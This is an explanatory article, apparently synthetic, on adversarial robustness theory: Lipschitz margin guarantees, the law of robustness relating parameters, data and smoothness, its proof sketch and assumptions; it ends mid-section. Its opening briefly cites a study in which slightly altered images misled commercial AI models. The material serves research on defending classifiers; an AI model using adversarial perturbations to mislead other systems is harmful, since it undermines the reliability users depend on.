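# Why adversarial robustness may need larger models or more data than ordinary accuracy: the Lipschitz argument and its limits

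## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust, and what has smoothness to do with it?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In machine learning, it is a model, usually a neural network, whose parameters are adjusted until its outputs agree with examples that people have already labelled. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. Researchers have known since about 2013 that networks that label ordinary images accurately will mislabel images with changes too slight for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is the ability to return the right label despite such perturbations.

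The weakness persists in current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used slightly altered images to mislead commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One kind of explanation is that a robust classifier may need far more parameters, or far more training examples, than a merely accurate one. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "robust" means.

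### Standard error and robust error

A classifier's standard error is the share of new, unaltered inputs that it labels wrongly. Its robust error is the share of new inputs that it labels wrongly either unaltered or after some perturbation of size at most r, called the perturbation radius.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and the classifier answers "plus" above 0 and "minus" otherwise. Ten test inputs sit at −5, −3, −2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 1.5, 2, 4 and 6. The true label is minus for the first five and plus for the rest. The classifier errs only at 0.3, so its standard error is 10%. Now suppose an adversary can move each input by up to r = 0.5. The input at −0.4 can cross zero, which raises the robust error to 20%. At r = 1 the input at 0.6 can cross as well, and the robust error is 30%. The mistake at 0.3 counts in both cases because the adversary can choose not to move an input, so robust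 error is never lower than standard error on the same inputs.

The size of a change to an image can be measured in different ways. An image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single number. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has d = 3,072, with each number between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 (about 0.031) is a change of ℓ∞ size 0.031 and ℓ2 size 1.74. Shifting just one number by 0.5 is a change of size 0.5 in both norms, which is about sixteen times as large as the first change in ℓ∞ but less than a third as large in ℓ2. A robust error is therefore meaningful only if its norm and radius are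 given.

Even the most robust models still make many errors under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered test images and 75.28% of them under attack, so its standard error is 6.4% and its robust error is about 25%. The best undefended model has a standard error of 0.5%.

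The true figure could be higher than 25%, because the estimate comes from a fixed set of four attack algorithms, which can miss perturbations that exist. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

The usual defence is adversarial training: training on inputs perturbed, at each step, so as to raise the model's loss, the number that measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

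minimise over the parameters θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model. The algorithm nudges the input in a direction that raises the loss, moves it back within distance r of the original if necessary, and repeats. The outer step then adjusts θ to lower the loss at the perturbed input. If the loss were small at every allowed perturbation, no attack within r could succeed. But training checks only the perturbations that its own attack finds around the training inputs.

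### What smoothness guarantees

Robustness can be measured by fixing r and counting errors, or by finding the smallest perturbation that changes each input's label. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey, lists both as standard measures. Smoothness is relevant to the second because it gives a lower bound on the smallest perturbation without any search for attacks.

Most two-class classifiers compute a score f(x), a real number, and answer with its sign. The Lipschitz constant L of f is the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, of the change in output to the distance between the inputs:

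|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · ‖x − z‖ for all x and z

A small L means a smooth function. If f is L-Lipschitz and the margin at x is m = |f(x)| > 0, no perturbation shorter than m/L changes the label. When f(x) is positive, such a perturbation δ lowers the score by at most L · ‖δ‖, which is less than m, so the score stays above zero. The same argument works for negative scores. Both L and the length of the perturbation must use the same norm.

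With more than two classes, the model computes one score per class and picks the highest. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the matching result for the ℓ2 norm: if the correct class's score exceeds the next highest by M, no perturbation shorter than M/(√2·L) can change the prediction. The √2 appears because moving the score vector a distance t changes the difference between any two scores by at most √2·t.

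In the number-line example the score is f(x) = x, with L = 1. The input at 0.6 has margin 0.6, and no move shorter than that takes it across zero. Changing the score to 10x raises L to 10, but it also multiplies every margin by ten and changes no decisions. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same labels everywhere and the same weaknesses. So L gives information about robustness only when compared with the margin. The theorems about L fix the scale by requiring the model to reproduce numerical labels, say −1 and +1. A model that does so exactly has margin 1 at every training input, so the guarantee covers a radius of 1/L.

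Applying the guarantee takes little computation once L is known, but computing L exactly for an ordinary network is also NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants together gives an upper bound on L, usually a loose one. Tsuzuku and colleagues developed a tighter bound, but for one network trained in the usual way it was still about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Some designers therefore build networks whose layers keep L at 1 by construction.

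A small Lipschitz constant L with a decent margin guarantees robustness, but a large L does not by itself show that a classifier lacks robustness, since the function may be steep only far from any data.

### Separated classes always admit a robust classifier

Some tasks may have no robust classifier, whatever the model size or amount of data. Whether one exists depends on how far apart the classes are. In the number-line example, the closest inputs with different labels are 0.3 and 0.6. At r = 0.5 an adversary can move either of them to 0.45. A classifier can give 0.45 only one label, so it must err on one of the two inputs. At radii below 0.15, a threshold at 0.45 makes no robust errors.

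This holds in any dimension. Let A and B be the sets of all inputs of the two classes, and suppose that they lie at least 2a apart. Write u for dist(x, A), the distance from x to the nearest point of A, and v for dist(x, B). Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, use the score

f(x) = (v − u) / (u + v)

On A the distance u is zero and the score is 1; on B it is −1. To bound its slope, take a second point x′ at distance t from x, with distances u′ and v′. Moving by t changes the distance to any set by at most t, so u and u′ differ by no more than t, and likewise v and v′. A little algebra gives

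f(x) − f(x′) = 2(vu′ − uv′) / [(u + v)(u′ + v′)]

and vu′ − uv′ equals v(u′ − u) + u(v − v′), whose size is at most (u + v)·t. The factor u + v cancels, leaving a difference of at most 2t/(u′ + v′). By the triangle inequality, any point's distances to A and to B add up to at least 2a. The difference is therefore at most t/a, which means that f is 1/a-Lipschitz. With margin 1 on both classes, the guarantee rules out robust errors at every radius below a.

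Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, had proved a similar result for a closely related score and checked whether real images meet the condition. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Half of that distance is more than three times the usual radius of 0.031. Closer pairs may exist among images nobody has collected, so this doesn't prove that the classes themselves are this far apart, but it makes today's robust errors hard to attribute to overlapping classes.

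The formula uses the sets A and B, which contain every input that could ever turn up, but a learner has only n examples. If the training examples replace A and B, the formula becomes a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example, which can be wrong on new inputs. Even someone who knew A and B completely would have to express the function with a finite number of parameters. Separation therefore guarantees that the function exists, but doesn't determine how many examples are needed to find it or how many parameters are needed to represent it.

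### Counting examples and parameters

Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error on new data. It can be defined for a single distribution of data or as a number that suffices for every distribution. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, apply the second, more demanding definition to robust error. Their sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which some learning method, on every distribution, has a high probability of achieving robust error close to that of the best classifier in a given class.

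For standard error, the key quantity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "plus above t, minus otherwise" can give a single point either label, but with two points, no choice of t makes the left one plus and the right one minus, so the VC dimension of this class is 1. For straight lines in the plane it is 3. A class is learnable in the ordinary sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows with it. In common types of network, the VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, so a task that requires an enormous VC dimension also requires a large network.

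Results about the model size or amount of data needed are usually stated in "order" notation. A quantity is of order √d if it lies within constant factors of √d, with constants that do not depend on d. O(·) marks an upper bound and Ω(·) a lower bound, and a tilde over either letter means that logarithmic factors are also omitted. Such a result describes how the required size or amount of data grows, but is not enough by itself to determine whether a particular network with ten million parameters is big enough.

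*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves the claim about parameters, which it calls the law of robustness. Let p be the number of parameters, and let the noise level σ² be the average variance of the label given the input, the part that no function of the input can predict. Under conditions on the data and the model, a model whose training error is below σ² by a margin ε has a Lipschitz constant L of at least about √(nd/p), for fixed ε and σ². (Many papers use ε for the perturbation radius, but here it is only this margin.) With p = n, the bound is about √d. It allows L to stay constant as n and d grow only if p is at least of order nd.

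A small Lipschitz constant makes a classifier robust, and small models that fit noisy data necessarily have a large one. A larger model can be smooth, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will produce a smooth one.

The claim about examples comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes a simple distribution on which one example is enough for low standard error, but low robust error requires a number of examples that grows roughly as √d.

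These results concern three different quantities, which the literature often treats as one. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is about how well a model fits its training data, considered together with its Lipschitz constant. Other work measures robust error on the training set. When that error is zero, the model has achieved robust memorisation, meaning that it gives the correct label to every training input and to every point within a set distance of it. Schmidt and colleagues' result is about robust error on new data, which is what a user of the classifier cares about.

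If a function with Lipschitz constant L fits labels of ±1 exactly, the margin argument shows that it achieves robust memorisation at any radius below 1/L. The converse is not true, because replacing a robust score with its sign leaves every label unchanged but makes the Lipschitz constant infinite.

A network that memorises its training data robustly can still fail on new data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it classified the whole training set correctly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge this mismatch. They adopt the view that a small robust error on new data "should imply" a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant, but they call the relation between the three an open problem.

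## Why does fitting noisy data smoothly take about n times d parameters?

The law of robustness relates the training error to the Lipschitz constant and does not involve new data. Solving n equations generally takes n unknowns, so one might expect a model with about n parameters to fit n labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting noisy labels with a smooth function takes about d times as many parameters. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had earlier conjectured this for two-layer networks.

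### The theorem

The training set has n independent examples, each with an input x of dimension d and a label y between −1 and 1. The model is a family of functions, one for each setting of its p parameters.

The theorem has three hypotheses. First, the parameters must be no larger in magnitude than some fixed power of n and d, and a small change in them must cause only a small change in the outputs. Second, the distribution of the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a property defined below, or be a mixture of distributions that do. Third, the labels must contain noise (σ² > 0).

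Then, with high probability over the choice of training set, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, give the law in this form. The original conference paper has ε in place of ε/σ, which is slightly weaker because σ is at most 1.

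Suppose the true labels are +1 and −1, and an annotator flips 10% of them at random. An input whose true label is +1 then has an average label of 0.8, with variance σ² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Even someone who knew every true label, but not which ones were flipped, could do no better than predict ±0.8, with a mean squared error of about 0.36. A network that reproduces every training label exactly has memorised the flips. Its training error is 0, which is below the noise level by ε = σ² = 0.36, so the factor ε/σ equals σ. If the labels are pure coin tosses, σ = 1 and the bound becomes √(nd/p).

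### Isoperimetry

A distribution satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) )

where E f is the average of f over the distribution. The probability of a given deviation from the average shrinks exponentially as the dimension d grows.

Gaussian inputs are the standard example of isoperimetry. Let the d coordinates of x be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so that x has length close to 1 when d is large. A linear function with slope L then has a standard deviation of L/√d. If the function depends on many coordinates, their random contributions mostly cancel, and if it depends on only one, that coordinate is small. Gaussian inputs satisfy the formula with c = 1, so any function with Lipschitz constant L, curved or not, has the same tail bound as a linear function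 of slope L.

On a sphere, points concentrate near the equator as the dimension grows. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, the height of a random point is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, so 90% of the surface lies more than 0.1 above or below the equator. *Concentration of measure in probability and high-dimensional statistical learning* (Aubrun, 2020) gives a bound for the same sphere in d dimensions. A function with L = 1 differs from its median by more than t on at most a share exp(−(d − 1)t²/2) of the sphere. Height is such a function, with median 0, so when d = 3,072, at most about 2 parts in 10 million of the sphere lie more than 0.1 above or below the equator, whichever direction is chosen as up.

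The name comes from a geometric fact about the sphere. Among all regions of a given area, a round cap gains the least area when you add every point within distance t of it. In high dimensions, a half-sphere gains almost all of the other half even when t is small, so almost every point on the sphere is close to any region of that size. A smooth function therefore cannot be well below its median on one sizeable region and well above it on another, because the two regions would have to be far apart.

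This makes it hard to fit labels of ±1 smoothly. For Gaussian inputs with d = 3,072, a function with L = 1 differs from its average by at least 1 with probability below 10⁻⁶⁶⁶, so it can't equal +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. If it fits the training labels, it does so with peaks or dips around particular training inputs, in regions so small that a fresh random input would almost never land in them. The proof uses this to derive how many parameters are needed.

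### The proof for labels that are coin tosses

Suppose that each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the input, and that fitting means reproducing every label exactly.

Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. If its average is at most 0, then f(x) = 1 requires a deviation of at least 1, which by isoperimetry has probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). If its average is positive, the same bound applies to f(x) = −1. Either way, there is one label that f takes only on a tiny share of inputs. About half of the n training examples carry that label. Their inputs are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that f fits the whole training set is at most about

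exp(−nd/L²)

without constants. With c = 1, d = 3,072 and L = 10, the chance of getting the rare label at one input is at most 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. For n = 50,000 evenly split labels, the chance of fitting them all is below 10⁻¹⁵⁹'⁰⁰⁰.

Even with no limit on its steepness, a fixed function matches n coin tosses with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ for n = 50,000. Requiring smoothness increases the size of the exponent from order n to order nd/L², giving the law its extra factor of d.

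We must also account for the chance that nearly all the labels are +1, because a nearly constant function would then fit them. This event depends only on the labels, so we add its small probability just once, however many functions the model contains.

Now consider a family of N functions, each with Lipschitz constant at most L. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a rule called the union bound. The chance that some function in the family fits is therefore at most

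N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

This is negligible unless log N is at least about nd/L². So if some function fits, L must be at least about √(nd/log N).

A model with real-valued parameters contains infinitely many functions, so Bubeck and Sellke approximate the family by a finite one, called a net. Suppose that the parameter settings lie in a region of diameter W, and that moving the parameters a distance s changes the output at any input by at most J·s. Then at most (60WJ/ε)^p settings are enough to bring every function in the family within ε/6 of one in the net. The number of parameters appears in the exponent because covering an interval takes a number of points proportional to its length divided by the spacing, and each additional parameter multiplies the count again. (The net for a given L contains only functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, so that the earlier bound applies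 to all of them.) Taking logarithms gives

log N ≤ p · log(60WJ/ε)

which is p times a logarithmic factor. Putting this into √(nd/log N) gives the law.

The argument needs the hypothesis about polynomial size here. W and J enter the bound only through a logarithm, so parameters as large as a power of n and d weaken it very little. In a network with D layers, J can grow exponentially with D, in which case its logarithm grows in proportion to D and the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)).

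A parameter stored in 32 bits has at most 2³² possible values. The number N of different functions that a network of fixed design with p such parameters can compute is therefore at most 2³²ᵖ, so log N is at most about 22p.

### Fitting approximately

Real training rarely brings the error to exactly zero, and real labels are not coin tosses. The full proof covers both cases by splitting each label into a predictable part and noise:

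y = g(x) + z

Here g(x) is the average label of inputs equal to x, and z has mean 0 whatever x is. The average of z² is σ². Squaring f(x) − y = (f(x) − g(x)) − z and averaging over the training examples gives

training error = avg (f − g)² − 2 · avg z(f − g) + avg z²

The first term on the right is never negative, and in a large sample the last term is close to σ². If the training error is at most σ² − ε, the middle term must therefore be large enough that the average of z(f − g) is at least about ε/2. So a function can fit below the noise level only if its values at the training inputs are correlated with the noise. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives an exact version, in which the average of z(f − g) is at least 3ε/8 whenever the average of z² is at least σ² − ε/4.

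For a smooth function, that much correlation is very unlikely. Write f − g as the sum of the fluctuation f − E f, the constant E f, and −g. The averages of z times the constant and of z times g are both close to zero in a large sample. Their failure, like that of the balance between labels, is a rare event that counts only once. So the average of z(f − E f) must itself be of order ε. By isoperimetry, the fluctuation at a typical input is no larger than about L/√d. Multiplying by noise of typical size σ and averaging over n independent examples gives a correlation of about σL/√(nd). The chance that one fixed function reaches ε instead is at most about

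exp( −ε²nd / (σ²L²) )

and the union bound over the net then gives L ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p), as before. The conference version of the proof uses only the fact that |z| is at most 2, which is why σ does not appear in its bound.

Without isoperimetry, the same reasoning limits the fluctuation only by a constant, since clipping the outputs to the range from −1 to 1 never worsens the fit. The resulting requirement is much weaker. Peter proves that fitting below the noise level by ε takes at least about nε² parameters, up to logarithms, whether or not the function is smooth. For fixed ε, this is the familiar one parameter per example.

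### Why the bound is nearly the best possible

A lower bound on L might be far below what any model can achieve. Bubeck and Sellke show that this one isn't, by writing down functions that nearly attain it. They put a bump at each training input:

f(x) = y₁·b(‖x − x₁‖) + … + yₙ·b(‖x − xₙ‖)

where b(0) = 1 and b falls smoothly to 0 at distance 1. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost at right angles, so they lie about 1.41 apart. As long as n is at most a fixed power of d, all pairs are more than 1 apart with probability very close to 1. At the training input xᵢ every bump except its own is then zero, so f(xᵢ) = yᵢ.

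The slope is easiest to check with narrower bumps that fall linearly to 0 at distance 1/2. These bumps do not overlap and have slope 2, so their sum has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, regardless of the number of examples or their labels. Each bump needs d parameters for its centre and one for its label, so the sum has n(d + 1) parameters. The law requires on the order of nd parameters for a constant L, so this construction matches it up to constant and logarithmic factors.

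An ordinary network can do this too. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, builds each bump from two ReLU neurons, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The pair for xᵢ computes the inner product of x with xᵢ, which is 1 when x = xᵢ. Its output is 0 until this product reaches 3/4, then rises linearly to 1. With 2n neurons, the network fits any n labels between −1 and 1 on the sphere with a Lipschitz constant below 5, provided that no two training inputs have an inner product with absolute value above 1/8. Random inputs satisfy this with high probability once d is at least a constant times log n.

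A similar function can fit the data with fewer parameters, but it has to be steeper. It uses only k = p/n coordinates of each input and places the bumps in that smaller space. The distances between random points shrink by a factor of about √(k/d), so the bumps have to be narrower by the same factor. Their slope rises to about √(d/k), which equals √(nd/p) and so matches the law's bound for every p between roughly n and nd. The construction fails when k is smaller than about log n, because some of the projected points then nearly coincide. It also does not have the form of an ordinary two-layer network, and Shmalo leaves open whether such networks can match the bound across the whole range of p when they have far fewer neurons than examples.

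These functions would be useless as classifiers because they are zero almost everywhere, so a new input would usually get no label. They serve only to show that the general bound on L cannot be improved under these hypotheses, except by constant and logarithmic factors.

### A worked example

For n = 50,000 coin-toss labels and random inputs of length about 1 in d = 3,072 dimensions, the product nd is about 154 million. These values of n and d match the CIFAR-10 training set, though its photographs are not random points. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the law gives the following values. The last column is the radius 1/L, the largest the margin argument can guarantee for an exact fit.

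| Parameters p | Parameters per example | Smallest L | Radius 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 10 million | 200 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 154 million | 3,072 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row corresponds to bump functions that use 200 of the 3,072 coordinates.

Fitting less noisy data requires fewer parameters. Under the law, an exact fit needs p to be at least about σ²nd/L². If the annotator flips only 1% of otherwise predictable labels, σ² is about 0.04, and the requirement for L = 1 drops from 154 million parameters to about 6 million.

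The entries in the table are not proven thresholds, because the table omits large constants. The explicit bound in the conference version includes a factor of 1/512, which reduces the 55 in the first row to 0.11, and the logarithm reduces it further. This is weaker than the trivial bound that L is at least 1, which holds for any function that takes the values +1 and −1 on a sphere of radius 1, because two points on that sphere are at most 2 apart. For coin-toss labels and 32-bit parameters, the simpler argument gives a stronger bound. With log N = 22p and c = 1, a network of fixed design with 50,000 parameters needs L of at least about 5.8 to fit 50,000 evenly split labels.

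### The law as a generalisation bound

The proof also implies that smooth models overfit less than their number of parameters suggests. The usual measure of a model family's ability to overfit is its Rademacher complexity, which is how well the family can fit random noise. To estimate it, we assign a random sign, +1 or −1, to each training input, find the function in the family that correlates best with those signs, and average that correlation over many draws of the signs.

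For N functions with values between −1 and 1, the standard bound on this quantity is of order √(log N/n). Bubeck and Sellke show that for L-Lipschitz functions on isoperimetric inputs it improves to the larger of 1/√n and L·√(log N/(nd)), up to constants. With log N of order p, the difference between the average loss on training data and on new data is then at most about

L · √(p/(nd))

plus a term of order 1/√n. Smoothness has the same effect as dividing the number of parameters by d/L². In the example with 10 million parameters, the standard bound is √200, or about 14, which is useless for a loss that lies between 0 and 1. For functions with L = 1 the new bound is about 0.26.

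No function can have a mean squared error below σ² on new data, because the noise in a new label can't be predicted from its input. A function whose training error is σ² − ε must therefore have an error at least ε higher on new data. This gap can be at most about L·√(p/(nd)), so the law follows: L must be at least about ε·√(nd/p).

This version of the argument works for any bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the model's output. In *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024) obtain similar laws more directly for losses that, like squared error, are smallest when the model predicts the average label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg and colleagues (2026) also find a requirement of order nd for classifiers.

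These bounds apply to the loss on unaltered inputs. They explain how a smooth network with far more parameters than examples can perform about as well on new data as on its training data, but they do not by themselves bound its robust error.

### Why distillation doesn't avoid the cost

Large networks take a lot of compute to run, so engineers often train one and then train a much smaller network to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. One might hope that distillation would produce a small, smooth network, with the large one needed only during training.

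The theorem's bound holds for all settings of the parameters at once, so it applies to any small network that fits the noisy labels, however the network was trained. Suppose a network with 154 million parameters fits the coin tosses of the worked example with L of about 1, and an engineer distils it into one with 10 million. By the same rough arithmetic, the smaller network either has L of at least about 4 or no longer fits the labels as closely. If its training error rises to the noise level, the theorem puts no limit on how smooth it can be. A small network can therefore learn the predictable part of what a large one has learned, but it can't also memorise the noise and remain equally smooth.

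Pruning removes most of a network's weights, and the choice of which to keep can depend on the training data, so counting only the remaining weights would understate how many functions were available. Kumar and colleagues prove a version of the law that replaces p with an effective number of parameters. This is the number of remaining weights, up to a logarithmic factor, plus the mutual information between the data and the pattern of kept weights, which is the number of bits the pattern reveals about the data. If pruning keeps 5% of 10 million weights, 500,000 remain, but the mutual information can be as high as about 2.9 million bits. Up to logarithmic factors, the effective number never exceeds the number of weights in the original network.

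They also tested whether such patterns add capacity in practice, using small networks and noisy data that included Gaussian inputs with random labels. With the same number of remaining weights, networks pruned after the full network had been trained could memorise more of the training set than networks pruned before any training. This is consistent with the pattern itself storing information about the data, but the experiments did not measure the Lipschitz constant.

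## Which assumptions does the law of robustness depend on?

The law's bound, L ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p), assumes label noise, a limit on the size of the parameters, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. Without label noise, no such bound can hold in general. If the parameters can be arbitrarily large, the bound holds for some networks and fails for others. Without isoperimetry, the bound can shrink by a factor of √d.

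### Label noise

Suppose the inputs come from two Gaussian clusters centred at u and −u, where u is a vector of length 1 and each coordinate has variance 1/d around its centre. The label is always +1 in the first cluster and −1 in the second. The function that computes 2u·x and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1 has d parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 2. When d = 3,072, its output differs from the label only if an input lies more than 27 standard deviations from its centre towards the other cluster, so the function fits 50,000 examples exactly and would also fit 50 billion.

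For n = 50,000 and p = d, √(nd/p) is about 224. The example meets the theorem's other conditions, which allow mixtures of Gaussians. But the theorem does not apply, because it requires training error below σ², which is 0 here. Bubeck and Sellke assume noise for the same reason, since without it a small family of functions could contain a smooth one that makes no errors.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If these mistakes were random flips of ±1 labels, σ² would be about 0.13. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, an exact fit with L = 1 would then take about 20 million parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, σ² measures only how much the label varies for a given input. A mistake that every annotator would make on the same photograph is predictable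 from the input and adds nothing to σ².

Bubeck and Sellke suggest reading σ² more loosely as the difficult part of the problem, roughly the standard error of a good model, but their theorem does not cover that reading. They believe some version of the law may hold without noise, but that proving it would require analyzing how training algorithms behave, not only which functions a model can represent.

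### Stopping at the noise level

Noisy labels force a function to be steep only if the function fits the noise. Suppose an annotator flips 10% of the labels in the two-cluster example at random, which makes the noise level σ² = 0.36. Multiplying the clipped function by 0.8 gives an expected squared error equal to the noise level, with a Lipschitz constant of 1.6 and still only 3,072 parameters. Reducing the training error below the noise level takes more parameters if the function is to stay smooth. With L = 1, the same rough arithmetic gives about 43,000 parameters for a training error of 0.35 and about 55 million for a training error of 0.

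Early stopping, which means ending training before the model has fitted its data completely, can therefore keep a model outside the law's scope. Bubeck and Sellke make this point, citing experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) on adversarial training as confirmation. Early stopping doesn't guarantee a smooth function, because the predictable part of the labels may itself change sharply with the input.

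The theorem also requires more data when the margin ε is small. In the version with explicit constants that Peter proves, nε² must be at least 4,096·log(16/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With δ = 5%, that is about 182,000 examples for ε = 0.36 and 236 million for ε = 0.01. Peter did not try to make these constants small, so the true thresholds may be much lower.

### The two-layer conjecture

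The law began as a conjecture about the simplest neural networks. In a two-layer network, each of m neurons computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function called the activation. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' values. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that for random inputs on a sphere and coin-toss labels, any such network that fits the data has

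L ≥ c·√(n/m)

for some constant c, whatever the size of its weights and whichever Lipschitz activation it uses. Each neuron has d input weights, a bias and an output weight, so p is about md, and √(n/m) is the same as √(nd/p).

About n/d neurons are enough to memorise the labels. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, that is around 16 neurons, up to constants, and the conjectured L at that size is about √d, or 55. A constant L would require about one neuron per example. Bubeck and colleagues also conjectured that two-layer networks can achieve every trade-off between these two extremes, but the networks they constructed for intermediate sizes have L of about n/m, where m is the number of neurons. This is larger than the conjectured √(n/m).

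Several weaker versions of the lower bound have been proved. One replaces L with the product of the activation's Lipschitz constant and the norms of the two layers, which is easier to handle. For networks without biases, this product is at least √(n/m). But the product is only an upper bound on L, often a loose one, so a network could have a large product and still be smooth.

Another of their results bounds L itself for any activation and any weights. A network with m neurons depends on its input only through m weighted sums, so only the input's projection onto an m-dimensional space affects the output. Two random inputs are about 1.4 apart, but their projections are typically only about 1.4·√(m/d) apart. If the inputs have opposite labels, the output must change by 2 over that shorter distance, so L must be at least of order √(d/m). Averaging over at least d such pairs rules out a projection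 chosen to keep all of them far apart. The bound matches the conjecture when n is about d but does not grow as n increases further.

Bubeck and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on random data. With n = 10,000 examples and n neurons, the steepest slope they measured stayed roughly constant as the input dimension d rose from 10 to 5,000. With only 10n/d neurons, it grew in proportion to √d. Both results fit the conjecture, but the researchers measured slopes only at 1,000 random inputs, so they could have missed steeper regions around the training points.

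Bubeck and Sellke proved the conjecture, up to logarithmic factors, for networks whose weights are no larger than a fixed power of n and d. This covers any network a computer can store in the usual number formats. The case of unlimited weights remained open.

### Three layers and unlimited weights

The law requires a limit on the size of the parameters, because one enormous number can encode a list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter.

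The construction divides the sphere into 2^d cells by the signs of the d coordinates and sets aside a thin strip around each boundary. The strips cover at most a tenth of the sphere. If n is at most 2^d/100, then with high probability at least three-quarters of the training inputs lie outside the strips and have a cell to themselves. There are 2^(2^d) ways to label the cells +1 or −1. For each labeling, some function matches the labels outside the strips and changes only within them, so its Lipschitz constant is at most of order d^1.5.

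The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem shows that each of these functions can be written as a two-layer network with its own specially designed activation. Bubeck and Sellke combine these activations into one very complicated activation by placing them on separate stretches of the number line. A third layer uses the adjustable parameter to select a function from the list. For any labels, some value of this single parameter reproduces at least three-quarters of them.

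With d = 50, the construction handles about 11 trillion examples with L of at most about 35,000, whereas √(nd/p) with p = 1 is about 24 million. This is consistent with the proof of the law, because the proof's union bound depends on the logarithm of the number of functions, which here is about 8 × 10¹⁴, more than nd. The law's lower bound on L is close to √(nd/p) only when each parameter adds a modest amount to that logarithm.

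Bubeck and Sellke do not know an explicit formula for the activation, and they leave open whether ordinary ReLU networks allow a similar construction. Deep networks with weights of ordinary size pose a milder problem, because the bound generally weakens as the number of layers grows. Most of this weakening disappears if the product of the layers' norms is at most polynomial in n and d.

### Two layers with weights of any size

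In July 2026 Shmalo proved the conjecture for two-layer networks with unlimited weights, up to one logarithmic factor, when the activation is continuous and piecewise linear, as ReLU is. For fixed ε, the bound has the form

L ≥ c·√( n / (m · log(C·mnd)) )

where c and C are constants. The logarithm is not negligible. With n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and m = 1,000, the conjectured √(n/m) is about 7, while the proven expression is about 1.4 if both constants are set to 1.

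A net over the weights would be infinite, so Shmalo builds one over the functions that the network computes. A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and rises at a constant slope on the other. The hyperplane where its slope changes is its kink. Neurons that share a kink can be merged into one, and a neuron whose kink lies outside the region of interest can be absorbed into a linear term. Every network then has the form

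f(x) = linear part + α₁·ReLU(u₁·x − t₁) + … + αₘ·ReLU(uₘ·x − tₘ)

where each uⱼ has length 1 and no two kinks coincide.

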